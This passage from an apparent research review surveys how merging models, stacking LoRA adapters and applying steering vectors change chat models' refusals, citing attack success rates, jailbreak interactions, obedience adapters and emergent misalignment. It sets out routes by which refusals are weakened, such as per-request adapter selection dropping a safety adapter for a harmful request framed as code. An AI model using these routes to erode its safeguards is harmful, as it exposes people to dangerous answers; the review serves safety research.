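
Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, a paper mainly about attacks that also includes a baseline without any. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters separately on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. For each chat model, they then merged every pair of the five fine-tuned versions and tested the ten resulting merges on AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests.

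The average ASR over the ten merges was 0% for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, 1% for Llama-3-8B, 3% for Qwen-7B, and 4% for DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B. The fine-tuned parent models also had near-zero ASR before merging. A single pass over each dataset at a low learning rate evidently did little to weaken refusals, although earlier work showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them.

Both parents in each merge came from the same safety-trained chat model, and both still refused harmful requests. Hammoud and colleagues' specialist models, by contrast, gave unsafe answers to 35% and 52% of the test prompts before merging. If effects on refusal roughly add, combining two task vectors that each barely change refusals should reduce them only slightly. The baseline supports this for ordinary task models tested on plain requests.

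The baseline doesn't show how much safety margin the merges had left. Blunt requests usually have wide margins, so a loss might show up only on requests closer to the refusal threshold, such as those that hide the same aim in a story or a role-play. The baseline also doesn't report false refusals. Because each figure is an average over ten merges, an attack success rate of 4% could mean that one merge answered 40% of the requests and the other nine answered none.

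### When one update is much larger than the other

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested harder prompts and found a different kind of loss. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google, on different safety skills. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, using the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests, using WildJailbreak, a much larger dataset. The researchers then merged the two versions at equal weights using four standard methods, with these results, in percent.

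| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merges kept most of the refuser's resistance to attack, but measuring only that would have missed two problems. First, the merges lost nearly all of the grader's skill. Even the best one graded less accurately than random guessing among the four levels, which would be right about 25% of the time. This suggests that the merged models often gave no grade at all. Second, they wrongly refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original chat model.

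An obvious explanation would be that the two fine-tunes pushed the weights in opposite directions and cancelled out. To check this, Choudhary and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of the two task vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\cos(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\,\lVert\tau_2\rVert} = 0.011.$$

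The vectors were almost perpendicular, so they cancelled very little overall. But the refuser's update was much larger, with a length between 0.84 and 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grader's. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, with the same learning rate and number of passes, so the refuser's weights had far more opportunity to change.

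Suppose the grader's update has length 1 and the refuser's has length 4.5, at right angles to it. Averaging halves both, so the squared length of the result is $(1 + 4.5^2)/4$. The grader's update accounts for $1/21.25$ of that squared length, or about 5%. Equal merge weights therefore gave the two updates very unequal influence. After halving, the refuser's update still produced refusals, but the grader's was too weak to produce grades.

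TIES makes the imbalance worse because its trimming and choice of signs both favour the larger update. It kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. SLERP behaved almost exactly like linear averaging because the weights of the two complete models point in nearly the same direction, which makes its arc almost a straight line.

The researchers then retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, as many as the grader had, and repeated the merges. Grading stayed at 10.5% with linear averaging and SLERP and at 0.4% with TIES, which suggests that the amount of data was not the whole explanation. Refusal of adversarial requests fell to between 59% and 69% for these three methods. DARE-TIES showed the opposite pattern from before, with grading at 20.0% and refusals at 29.2%.

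Choudhary and colleagues interpret the rerun as support for the role of update size, but they note a confound. The retrained refuser had a smaller update, but it also refused fewer adversarial requests, 77.0% instead of 88.0%. Scaling the original two updates to equal length and merging them again would separate these explanations, but they left that to future work. The DARE-TIES merge also recovered less than it first appears. It still graded below chance and refused at almost the same rate as the original chat model, so it had lost most of what both parents learned.

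They also looked for the damage inside the network by switching off attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The grader needed 76 of the model's 104 heads, and the refuser needed 63. After linear averaging, 82% of the heads that only the refuser needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the grader needed. But across the four methods, the merged models still relied on roughly half or more of the grader's heads, even though they could not grade. Checking whether a merged model uses the same parts of the network as its parent would therefore have missed this failure.

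The experiment covers one pair of skills in one small model. The result favoured refusal because the refuser had the larger update. Merging a lightly trained safety model with a heavily trained task model could therefore weaken refusal, though this experiment did not test that.

### Merging models or mixing their training data

A developer who wants several qualities in one model can also train it once on mixed data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with ten preference datasets. For merging, they trained five models, each on data labelled for one or two of the three qualities, and tested 12 methods of combining them. For mixing, they trained single models on blends of the data chosen in three ways. Their overall score is the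 relative gain over the original chat model, averaged across the three qualities.

The best merge beat the best mixture on both models, gaining 14.97% against 10.16% on Llama and 3.36% against 1.53% on Mistral. It used RESM, the researchers' own method, which splits each task vector into singular components (the independent directions that make up a matrix) and reweights them to reduce noise. Plain weight averaging gained 7.39% on Llama and only 0.04% on Mistral, less than the best mixture on both. TIES gained less than 1% on either model. The study therefore favours merging only if the developer picks the right method.

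The harmlessness score averages two quite different tests. SaladBench measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests. A model scores higher on OR-Bench, as used here, when it wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests. Both scores below are percentages.

| Model | Llama: SaladBench | Llama: OR-Bench | Mistral: SaladBench | Mistral: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
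| Trained on harmlessness data only | 92.4 | 27.9 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama, the merge's harmlessness score rose by about a third, entirely because of fewer false refusals. Its safety on harmful requests fell slightly. The data mixture improved on both measures, but it removed fewer false refusals than the merge and had a smaller overall gain. A developer concerned mainly about harmful answers would still have preferred the mixture.

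On Mistral, the merge did better than the mixture on both tests. It kept most of the improvement in handling harmful requests from harmlessness training, and avoided the extra false refusals that came with it. Its honesty score fell from 62.2 to 61.5. So a single score for harmlessness or overall alignment can rise while one part of safety behavior gets worse.

### Larger models

The merges described so far involve models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, covers models of up to 32 billion. It merges a version of Qwen2.5-Instruct that had extra safety training with a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench in percent, where lower is safer.

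| Size | Safety parent | Reasoning parent | Linear merge | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8 | 46 | 31 | 40 | 2 (broken) | 0 (broken) |
| 14B | 6 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 56 | 3 |
| 32B | 4 | 26 | 6 | 11 | 46 | 6 |

Task arithmetic here means adding both task vectors to the base model at a strength of 0.3. At 32 billion parameters, linear averaging kept the attack success rate (ASR) close to that of the safety parent. But TIES produced a model that answered nearly half of the harmful requests, far more than either parent, so size alone evidently does not keep a merged model safe.

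The linear merge had a low ASR and kept the refusals, but it lost the reasoning skill that the merge was meant to preserve. The reasoning parent solved 73% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and the safety parent 23%, but the linear merge solved only 17%. A merge made with the paper's proposed method had an ASR of 4% and solved 57% of the problems. This method uses gradients to find which weights matter for safety and which for reasoning, then takes each weight's change from at most one parent.

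The two broken merges at 7 billion parameters look like the safest models in the table. They solved less than 1% of a set of school mathematics problems and produced barely intelligible text. HarmBench's classifier marks an attack as successful only when it finds harmful content, so it counts gibberish as a failed attack. In *LED-Merging* (2025), a study of merges of safety, mathematics and coding models, some merged models refused every request and others repeated the instruction template. Both faults also made the attack success rate misleadingly low.

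Developers also use merging to build much larger models. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes a 111-billion-parameter model that the company built by averaging the weights of several experts, including one for safety. Cohere merged experts once after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. It found that giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in that expert's domain, but the resulting losses in other domains were much harder to predict.

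The Command A team also ran merges that left out one expert at a time, and found what they call collisions, where one expert made the others worse. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data could cause one. To address this, they included some data from other domains in each expert's training, and they concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than each expert's peak performance. They also trained the model further after the merge, and this had the biggest effect on whether it answered safely and helpfully. Command A is therefore good evidence that merging can be part of building a safety-trained model, but weaker evidence that refusals survive a merge without further training.

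He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison of merging methods in *MergeBench*. They fine-tuned 40 specialists from eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, covering instructions, mathematics, languages, coding and safety. They divided each merged model's score in a domain by the specialist's score and averaged the results. By this measure, merging worked better on stronger base models. But the average can hide a serious loss of safety. A merged model that matched the specialists in four domains but kept only half of the safety specialist's score would still average 0.9.

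### Why the results differ

The safety of the parent models explains the clearest contrast, between the near-zero ASR of Zhe and colleagues' merges and the losses that Hammoud and colleagues found. The less safe parent can be a base model as well as a specialist. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models, which have no safety training. As the share of the base model grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell until they levelled off near those of the base, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved. This fits the view that safety training suppresses what a model knows without erasing it, and that merging can weaken the suppression.

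The same paper argues that a merge of a chat model and its base must be at least as safe as the base alone. This seems plausible for a simple average, but merged models can be less safe than both parents. This happened with Hammoud and colleagues' domain-only TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH and with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter TIES merges in *ReasonAny*, although none of these merges combined a chat model with its own base.

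How the parents are combined makes a large difference. Hammoud and colleagues tested weighted averages of two pairs of models, and *ReasonAny* reports linear averages of four pairs, including one based on Llama-3.1-8B. Judged by BeaverTails safety scores or HarmBench attack success rate, none of the six averages was less safe than its worse parent. But on SafeChain, which rates the safety of a model's reasoning, three of the four averages in *ReasonAny* scored slightly below both parents, and the 7-billion-parameter one also did worse than both on a third safety test. In the Llama tests in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, plain averaging stayed within the range of the five parents on SaladBench, while TIES fell slightly below all of them. In Hammoud and colleagues' three-model merge, however, a weighted average scored 62.3, below the weakest parent's 65.0.

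Most of these results fit the additive picture, in which an average cannot lower a refusal score by more than its most harmful component does. That limit does not apply to TIES, even when effects add, because deleting entries and choosing signs can produce a weight change outside the range between the parents.

TIES sometimes preserves safety behavior better than averaging. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged a safety adapter with four task adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model. The merged model refused 53.5% of HarmBench requests with TIES and 25.5% with averaging. Averaging reduces each of the five adapters to a fifth of its strength, whereas TIES leaves trimmed entries out of its average, so it may better preserve a refusal-producing change that is concentrated in a few weights. Choudhary and colleagues' experiment also suggests that TIES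 favours whichever parent's weights changed most. If that was the reasoning model in *ReasonAny*, it would help explain why TIES did so badly there, but that paper does not compare the sizes of the two updates.

How a developer chooses among candidate merges can matter as much as the merging method. When Hammoud and colleagues' search scored candidates only on domain questions, nothing in the score favored safe merges. Kozodoi and colleagues also tested Greedy Soup, which adds components one at a time and keeps those that raise a validation score. They suggest that it may leave out the safety adapter when that adapter lowers accuracy on other tasks.

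## What happens to refusals when LoRA adapters are stacked

In published tests of stacked LoRA adapters, a safety adapter produced fewer refusals than it did alone, and a harmful adapter lost much of its effect when combined with a harmless one. There is far less evidence about ordinary task adapters stacked on a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.

### A safety adapter merged with three task adapters

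Zhang and colleagues trained four adapters each for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, three adapters covered language understanding, school mathematics and programming, and the fourth was trained to refuse using the Saferpaca dataset. The base models had no chat training, so the refusals came from the fourth adapter. The experiment measures how much merging weakens an added safety skill, but it doesn't show whether a chat model would lose its own safety training.

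Each of the four adapters had a weight of 0.4 in the merge. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI prompts refused, accuracy on GSM8K for mathematics, and the percentage of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts for code. The first row gives each adapter's score on its own task.

| Method | Llama: refusals | Llama: mathematics | Llama: code | Mistral: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 91.6 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.9 |
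| Concatenation | 84.4 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 75.6 |
| Linear | 79.4 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 76.6 |
| TIES | 77.8 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| Magnitude pruning | 74.4 | 50.3 | 42.4 | 80.9 |
| DARE | 74.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 83.4 |

Every merge refused less often than the safety adapter alone, but the merging methods ranked in nearly the opposite order on the two models. Concatenation kept the most refusals on Llama and the fewest on Mistral, while DARE did the opposite. A deployer therefore can't choose a merging method based on results from another model. Choosing by task scores would not have helped either, since the Llama merge with the best code score refused the fewest harmful requests.

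With concatenation, the safety adapter ran at 40% strength and still produced most of its refusals on Llama. When Kozodoi and colleagues averaged five adapters at 20% each, the model refused only 25.5% of HarmBench requests. The models and benchmarks differ, but the contrast fits the idea that a safety adapter stops working below some strength.

Strength may also explain part of the gap between concatenation and linear merging on Llama. If Zhang and colleagues' code squared the merge weights, as their formula for linear merging does, each trained change kept only $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of its strength.

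The refusal rates don't show how much of the added skill survived, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the base models refused without any adapter. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define retention as

$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{merged}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

If Llama-3-8B already refused 20% of the requests, concatenation retained 64.4 of the 71.6 percentage points that the safety adapter added, or 90%. If it already refused 70%, concatenation retained 14.4 of 21.6 points, or 67%. Tang and colleagues report retention scores for a merge of five adapters, in which the safety adapter retains the least under nearly every method, with 58.3% under averaging. However, these scores come from a simulator and pilot runs, and Tang and colleagues describe them as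 illustrating the expected ordering, so they are not good evidence about real adapters.

The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. This omission matters most for the TIES merge on Mistral, which refused 81.9% of harmful requests but scored 31.3% on language understanding, compared with 86.9% for the language adapter alone. Some of its refusals may have resulted from damage to the model that would also have made it refuse harmless requests.

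Zhang and colleagues also merged the three task adapters without the safety adapter, on Llama only and at a weight of 0.5. They did not report refusal scores for these merges, though the scores would have been a useful control. The task scores suggest that the safety adapter did not cause the poor code results, since concatenation scored 21.8% on code with three adapters and 22.3% with four. With three adapters, mathematics was slightly worse, at 54.5%, and language understanding was slightly better, at 86.4% instead of 85.0%.

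### Random and sparse adapters

Zhang and colleagues ran these merges to test their own adapter, LoRI (LoRA with reduced interference), which fills $A$ with random numbers, freezes it, and trains only $B$. LoRI-D trains all of $B$, while the sparse version, LoRI-S, trains only 10% of its entries. To choose those entries, the researchers train all of $B$ once and mark the largest entries across all layers. They then reset $B$ to zero and train only the marked entries.

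Freezing $A$ at random values makes separately trained adapters nearly orthogonal. The inner product of two adapters is

$$\langle A_1B_1, A_2B_2\rangle = \mathrm{Tr}\left(B_1^\top A_1^\top A_2 B_2\right),$$

so it is small whenever $A_1^\top A_2$ is small. Suppose the entries of both $A$ matrices are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and each column has 4,096 entries. An entry of $A_1^\top A_2$ is then a sum of 4,096 random products that mostly cancel, and its typical size is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The matching diagonal entries of $A_1^\top A_1$ are sums of squares, which cannot cancel, and come to about 4,096. The columns of the two matrices therefore have cosines of around $1/64$.

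When LoRI-D adapters were merged by concatenation, Llama refused 86.6% of harmful requests, compared with 92.8% with the LoRI-D safety adapter alone. The merged score was 2.2 points higher than with ordinary LoRA. The merged scores are all consistent with a test of 320 requests, so the difference would be about seven requests and could easily be chance. LoRI-D's advantage on code was much larger, with a score of 62.2% compared with 22.3% for ordinary LoRA. With LoRI-S adapters merged at a weight of 0.3, the refusal rate was 84.7%.

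On Mistral, concatenated LoRI-D adapters had a refusal rate of 83.8%, a clearer improvement over the 75.6% for ordinary LoRA. But even with LoRI, the rate depended on the merging method. It was 89.1% when the same four adapters were merged with DARE and only 68.4% with TIES.

Like other orthogonal updates, nearly orthogonal adapters may still interfere with each other. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced the outputs of merged adapters to be strictly orthogonal, but this did not separate the adapters' meanings. They suggest that orthogonality alone may not be enough for adapters to combine cleanly. Their adapters represented concepts such as an object or a style, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals.

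### Training a task adapter on top of a safety adapter

Zhang and colleagues considered even 86.6% too low for uses that need strong safety guarantees. They instead trained each task adapter on top of a safety adapter, and sparse training preserved refusals best. After task training, LoRI-S refused harmful requests more often than the LoRI-D safety adapter did on its own.

The sparse selections help explain this. Safety training and task training each change 10% of the entries in $B$, and the selections for any two tasks share only about 1% of all entries, roughly what random selection would give. Task training can therefore overwrite only about a tenth of the entries that safety training used. However, the sparse adapters generally learned the tasks less well than LoRI-D, which could change all of $B$.

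Zhang and colleagues did not merge several adapters trained this way, but that would be a natural next test. If every adapter carries the same safety change, averaging them should preserve that change better than it preserves the change from a safety adapter that makes up only a quarter of the mixture.

### A safety adapter combined with an obedience adapter

The closest adapter test on a safety-trained chat model used a task adapter that weakens refusals. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat on 30 examples in which the model plays an "absolutely obedient agent". Earlier work had shown that such data can break a chat model's refusals even though the instructions themselves are harmless. They trained a second adapter on 10 to 30 harmful requests with safe responses, and combined the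 two by concatenation:

$$W = W_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{safety}}.$$

GPT-4 rated each answer to the HEx-PHI requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers rated 5. This measure is stricter than most attack success rates because it excludes answers that GPT-4 considered only somewhat harmful.

| Safety weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
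|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate (%) | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the last step, when the safety weight rose from 0.3 to 0.4. A deployer who tested the combination at 0.4 and then lowered the weight slightly to recover some helpfulness could lose most of the protection. Under the margin picture, a jump like this would occur if many requests had similar margins and crossed the refusal threshold together.

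The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the safety adapter, because raising $\lambda$ also weakens the obedience adapter. Running the obedience adapter alone at a strength of 0.6 would have separated the two effects. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.4 also made the model refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, in a test on 50 XSTest requests. Gudipudi and colleagues judged 0.3 the better balance, though about a third of the answers at that setting still received the worst possible rating. They also built part of their safety data from XSTest, so the test of false refusals may not have been fully independent of the training.

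### Adapters that cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model learns from narrow training. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested what happens when an adapter that causes this misbehavior is only one part of a mixture. It used adapters trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, for the chat models Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

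They merged each misaligned adapter with a second adapter, using weights that summed to one, and asked the merged models general questions. A language model judged which of the coherent answers were misaligned. The table shows the percentage of the original broad misalignment that remained. When the second adapter was also misaligned, the merged model's score is compared with the weighted average of the two adapters' separate scores.

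| Weight of second adapter | Qwen: misaligned partner | Qwen: harmless partner | Llama: misaligned partner | Llama: harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |

The additive picture can explain the contrast. If the medical and financial adapters push the model in a similar direction, combining them at half strength gives about one full-strength push. A harmless adapter adds no such push, so the misaligned adapter paired with it acts at only half strength. At half strength, about 1% of the misbehavior remained, rather than the 50% expected if it fell in proportion to strength, which again suggests a threshold.

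These results should not reassure a deployer who adds adapters at full strength. Zhou and Rodolà's weights always summed to one, so adding a harmless adapter also turned the misaligned one down. When they turned it down without adding anything, the results changed in the same direction. Running both adapters at full strength would not weaken the misaligned one, so safety would depend on whether the other adapter counteracted the misbehavior. At least one adapter seems to have done this. In most tests, they rescaled the second adapter to match the size of the first, but when they left a retrieval adapter at its natural size on Llama, giving it 10% of the total weight removed both the broad and the narrow misbehavior.

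Dilution also removed broad misbehavior sooner than the harm the adapter had directly learned. For the medical adapter on Qwen, mixing in a 40% share of a harmless adapter left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the misaligned answers to medical questions. The narrow harm outlasted the broad harm by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 28 settings, and the reverse never happened. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that it was safe even though it still gave dangerous medical advice.

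Merging methods that aim to reduce interference removed more of the misbehavior than linear merging did. When another adapter made up 10% of the merge on Qwen, linear merging kept 85% of both the broad and the narrow misbehavior, while TIES kept 48% of the broad and 66% of the narrow. Pruning the smallest entries in the misaligned adapter's weight change had less effect. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment on Qwen, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. This suggests that a deployer can't count on removing small entries to eliminate the harm.

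None of these scores measures refusals. A model can give reckless financial advice and still refuse to help with a weapon, so a deployer would need to test for both.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes another way to deal with a misaligned adapter. The procedure merges the adapter into the base model, then trains a new adapter on well-behaved answers. Because this is further training on a model that already contains the harmful change, it can't show how two independently trained adapters would combine.

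### Harmless adapters on a chat model

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that stacks several harmless LoRA adapters on a safety-trained chat model and compares the model's refusals with its refusals under each adapter alone. The closest evidence is from Zhe and colleagues, who merged fine-tuned chat models and found that the merged models still refused plainly worded harmful requests. Researchers who stack adapters often use chat models but measure only the models' skills. For example, Su and colleagues merged large libraries of adapters on Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct and scored the results on ten benchmarks for reasoning, question answering and code.

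In *Audit Before You Merge*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) came close to running the missing experiment but did not test refusals. They stacked four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding all four at full strength lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7% to 60.3% and the code score on HumanEval from 62.8% to 44.5%.

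Their mathematics results can still show whether the adapters' effects add. Alone, the code adapter changed the GSM8K score by −2.2 points, the mathematics adapter by −4.7, the general one by −5.3 and the medical one by +1.6, for a total of −10.6. The full stack lost 10.5 points in the main run and 9.2 in a later one, so the sum of the separate effects predicted the combined loss well. At half strength, however, the stack scored 70.5%, almost the same as the original model, whereas a proportional effect would have lowered the score by about five points. Refusals might follow the same pattern, but these results cannot confirm it.

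The paper's main concern is that many public adapters are unsuitable for the model a developer wants to use. Its audit checks whether an adapter names exactly the right base model and whether its weight change is large enough to have an effect. To pass the second check, the weight change must have a total Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of at least 1. Two of the researchers' initial candidates failed the audit. One, advertised for code, had a norm of 0.02 and changed almost nothing. The other had Llama 3 as its base model instead of Llama 3.1, and its norm was about 46, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for the four approved adapters.

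To measure the effect of these failures, Aharon and colleagues replaced two approved adapters with the two faulty ones. The loss on GSM8K grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points, an increase of about 12, which the paper's summary rounds to 10. Nearly all of the increase came from the adapter with the wrong base. Adding that adapter to the approved four lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-empty one lowered it only to 61.2%. Researchers who included the wrong-base adapter in an experiment could easily mistake this damage for interference between adapters.

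They also sampled 80 adapters from Hugging Face search results, 40 each for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six passed, all for Llama. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 named a different base model. Many of these probably work well on their intended model, so the result shows how easy it is to pick the wrong adapter from search results, not that most public adapters are defective.

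Both faults also matter for safety tests. A near-empty adapter leaves the model unchanged, so it passes any safety test that the base model passes, and a near-empty safety adapter gives no protection. The wrong-base adapter is harder to detect by running it. When Aharon and colleagues compared next-word predictions on ten short prompts, its effect was within the range of the approved adapters, and they could identify it only by the base model named in its configuration file. An adapter that passes both checks may still be unsafe, since they can't detect a backdoor or training that weakens refusals.

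### Adapters chosen for each request

So far the stack has been the same for every request. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes LoGo, a method that chooses a new combination of adapters for each input. It suits a deployer who has hundreds of adapters and doesn't know in advance what users will ask. The researchers trained 260 adapters for each of three base models, and LoGo mixes 20 of them at a time.

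LoGo first runs the request through the model once with every adapter attached. At the last layer, it records what each adapter $i$ adds to the activation $h$ of the request's final token, and scores the adapter by the length of that addition:

$$s_i = \lVert \Delta W_i h \rVert.$$

Another version scores each adapter by how concentrated its addition is. LoGo then keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and weights each one by its share of their total score, $w_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$. The weighted mixture generates the answer.

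Suppose a much smaller pool holds a safety adapter, a translation adapter and a coding adapter, and LoGo keeps the two with the highest scores. If their scores on one request are 6, 3 and 1, the safety adapter gets a weight of two-thirds and the translation adapter one-third. If their scores on another request are 2, 3 and 6, LoGo drops the safety adapter. If that second request is a harmful one written as a coding task, the model answers it without the adapter meant to make it refuse. Some safety methods use a gate to switch on a safety adapter for risky requests, but LoGo's scores only measure how strongly each adapter responds, not whether the request is risky.

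With 260 adapters there are about $4 \times 10^{29}$ possible sets of 20, before counting different weights. A deployer can't test them all, and a safety test covers only the combinations selected for its requests. A safety adapter may be too weak to help even if it is selected, because 20 adapters with equal scores would each get a weight of 0.05. Lee and colleagues evaluated LoGo on 27 datasets for tasks such as translation, reasoning and question answering, none of which measures refusals.

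Scoring by length also favours adapters with large weight changes, whether or not they suit the request. The wrong-base adapter that Aharon and colleagues found had a much larger norm than any approved adapter, so a system like LoGo could select it often. Such a system would almost never select a near-empty safety adapter.

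## What one steering vector does to refusals

A vector that steers a model towards a harmless quality, such as openness or tidy formatting, can also change how often the model refuses harmful requests. The change is often small for plainly worded requests, but it tends to be much larger when the request comes with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past refusals. All the experiments in this section test one steering intervention at a time on chat models that already refuse, so they measure the separate effects that any prediction about a combination has to start from.

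### Vectors for personality traits

Li and colleagues chose nine traits with no explicit connection to refusing, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and a survival instinct, and built steering vectors for them. They tested the vectors on six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single layer, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and asked it the 100 harmful JailbreakBench questions. They then repeated the tests with two simple jailbreaks, one that dictates how the answer must begin and one that forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

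Steering raised the ASR by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The change was typically under 15 points on plain requests, but under the jailbreaks some vectors often raised the ASR by more than 30. The table shows the average absolute change in percentage points across all vectors and multipliers.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak on the opening | Jailbreak on refusal wording |
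|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

A figure caption in the same paper conflicts with the numbers for plain requests. It gives Qwen 14B an ASR of 4% without steering and 42% with the self-awareness vector alone. On plain requests, that 38-point rise would be far outside the typical range and more than ten times this model's average change. The caption may describe a test that included a jailbreak. Either way, the averages are a better guide to the effect of a single vector.

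The margin explains why jailbreaks matter so much. In the earlier invented example, a harmful request scores 10 and the model refuses anything above 6. A vector alone lowers the score to 7 and a jailbreak alone lowers it to 8, so the model refuses in both cases. Together they lower it to 5, and the model answers. A test with plain requests would not have shown that the vector had removed three-quarters of the margin.

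Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The Qwen results under jailbreaks mostly support this, although the 32-billion-parameter model changed less than the 14-billion-parameter one under the jailbreak on the opening. There was no such trend on plain requests.

A trait's name does not reliably predict how its vector affects refusals. Sycophancy and openness vectors generally raised the attack success rate (ASR), as one might expect from traits that make a model more agreeable. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights both lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so subtracting an unwanted trait can weaken refusals just as easily as adding a desirable one.

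A lower attack success rate (ASR) did not always mean that the model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. This suggests that both vectors partly changed how readily the model refuses requests in general.

Tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers measured accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For three of the vectors at full strength, TriviaQA scores did not change on any Qwen model. MMLU scores usually moved by less than five points, but Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3.

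### Overlap with the refusal direction

If trait names don't predict the effect on refusals, the geometry of the vectors might. Li and colleagues compared each steering vector $v$ with the model's refusal direction $\hat r$, using their cosine similarity. They measured the vector's effect as the average change in ASR per unit of multiplier,

$$s(v) = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1.5) - \mathrm{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

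and fitted a straight line for each model:

$$s(v) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r) + \varepsilon.$$

A negative $\gamma_1$ means that vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raise the ASR and vectors pointing along it lower it. $R^2$ is the share of the differences in ASR between vectors that the line accounts for.

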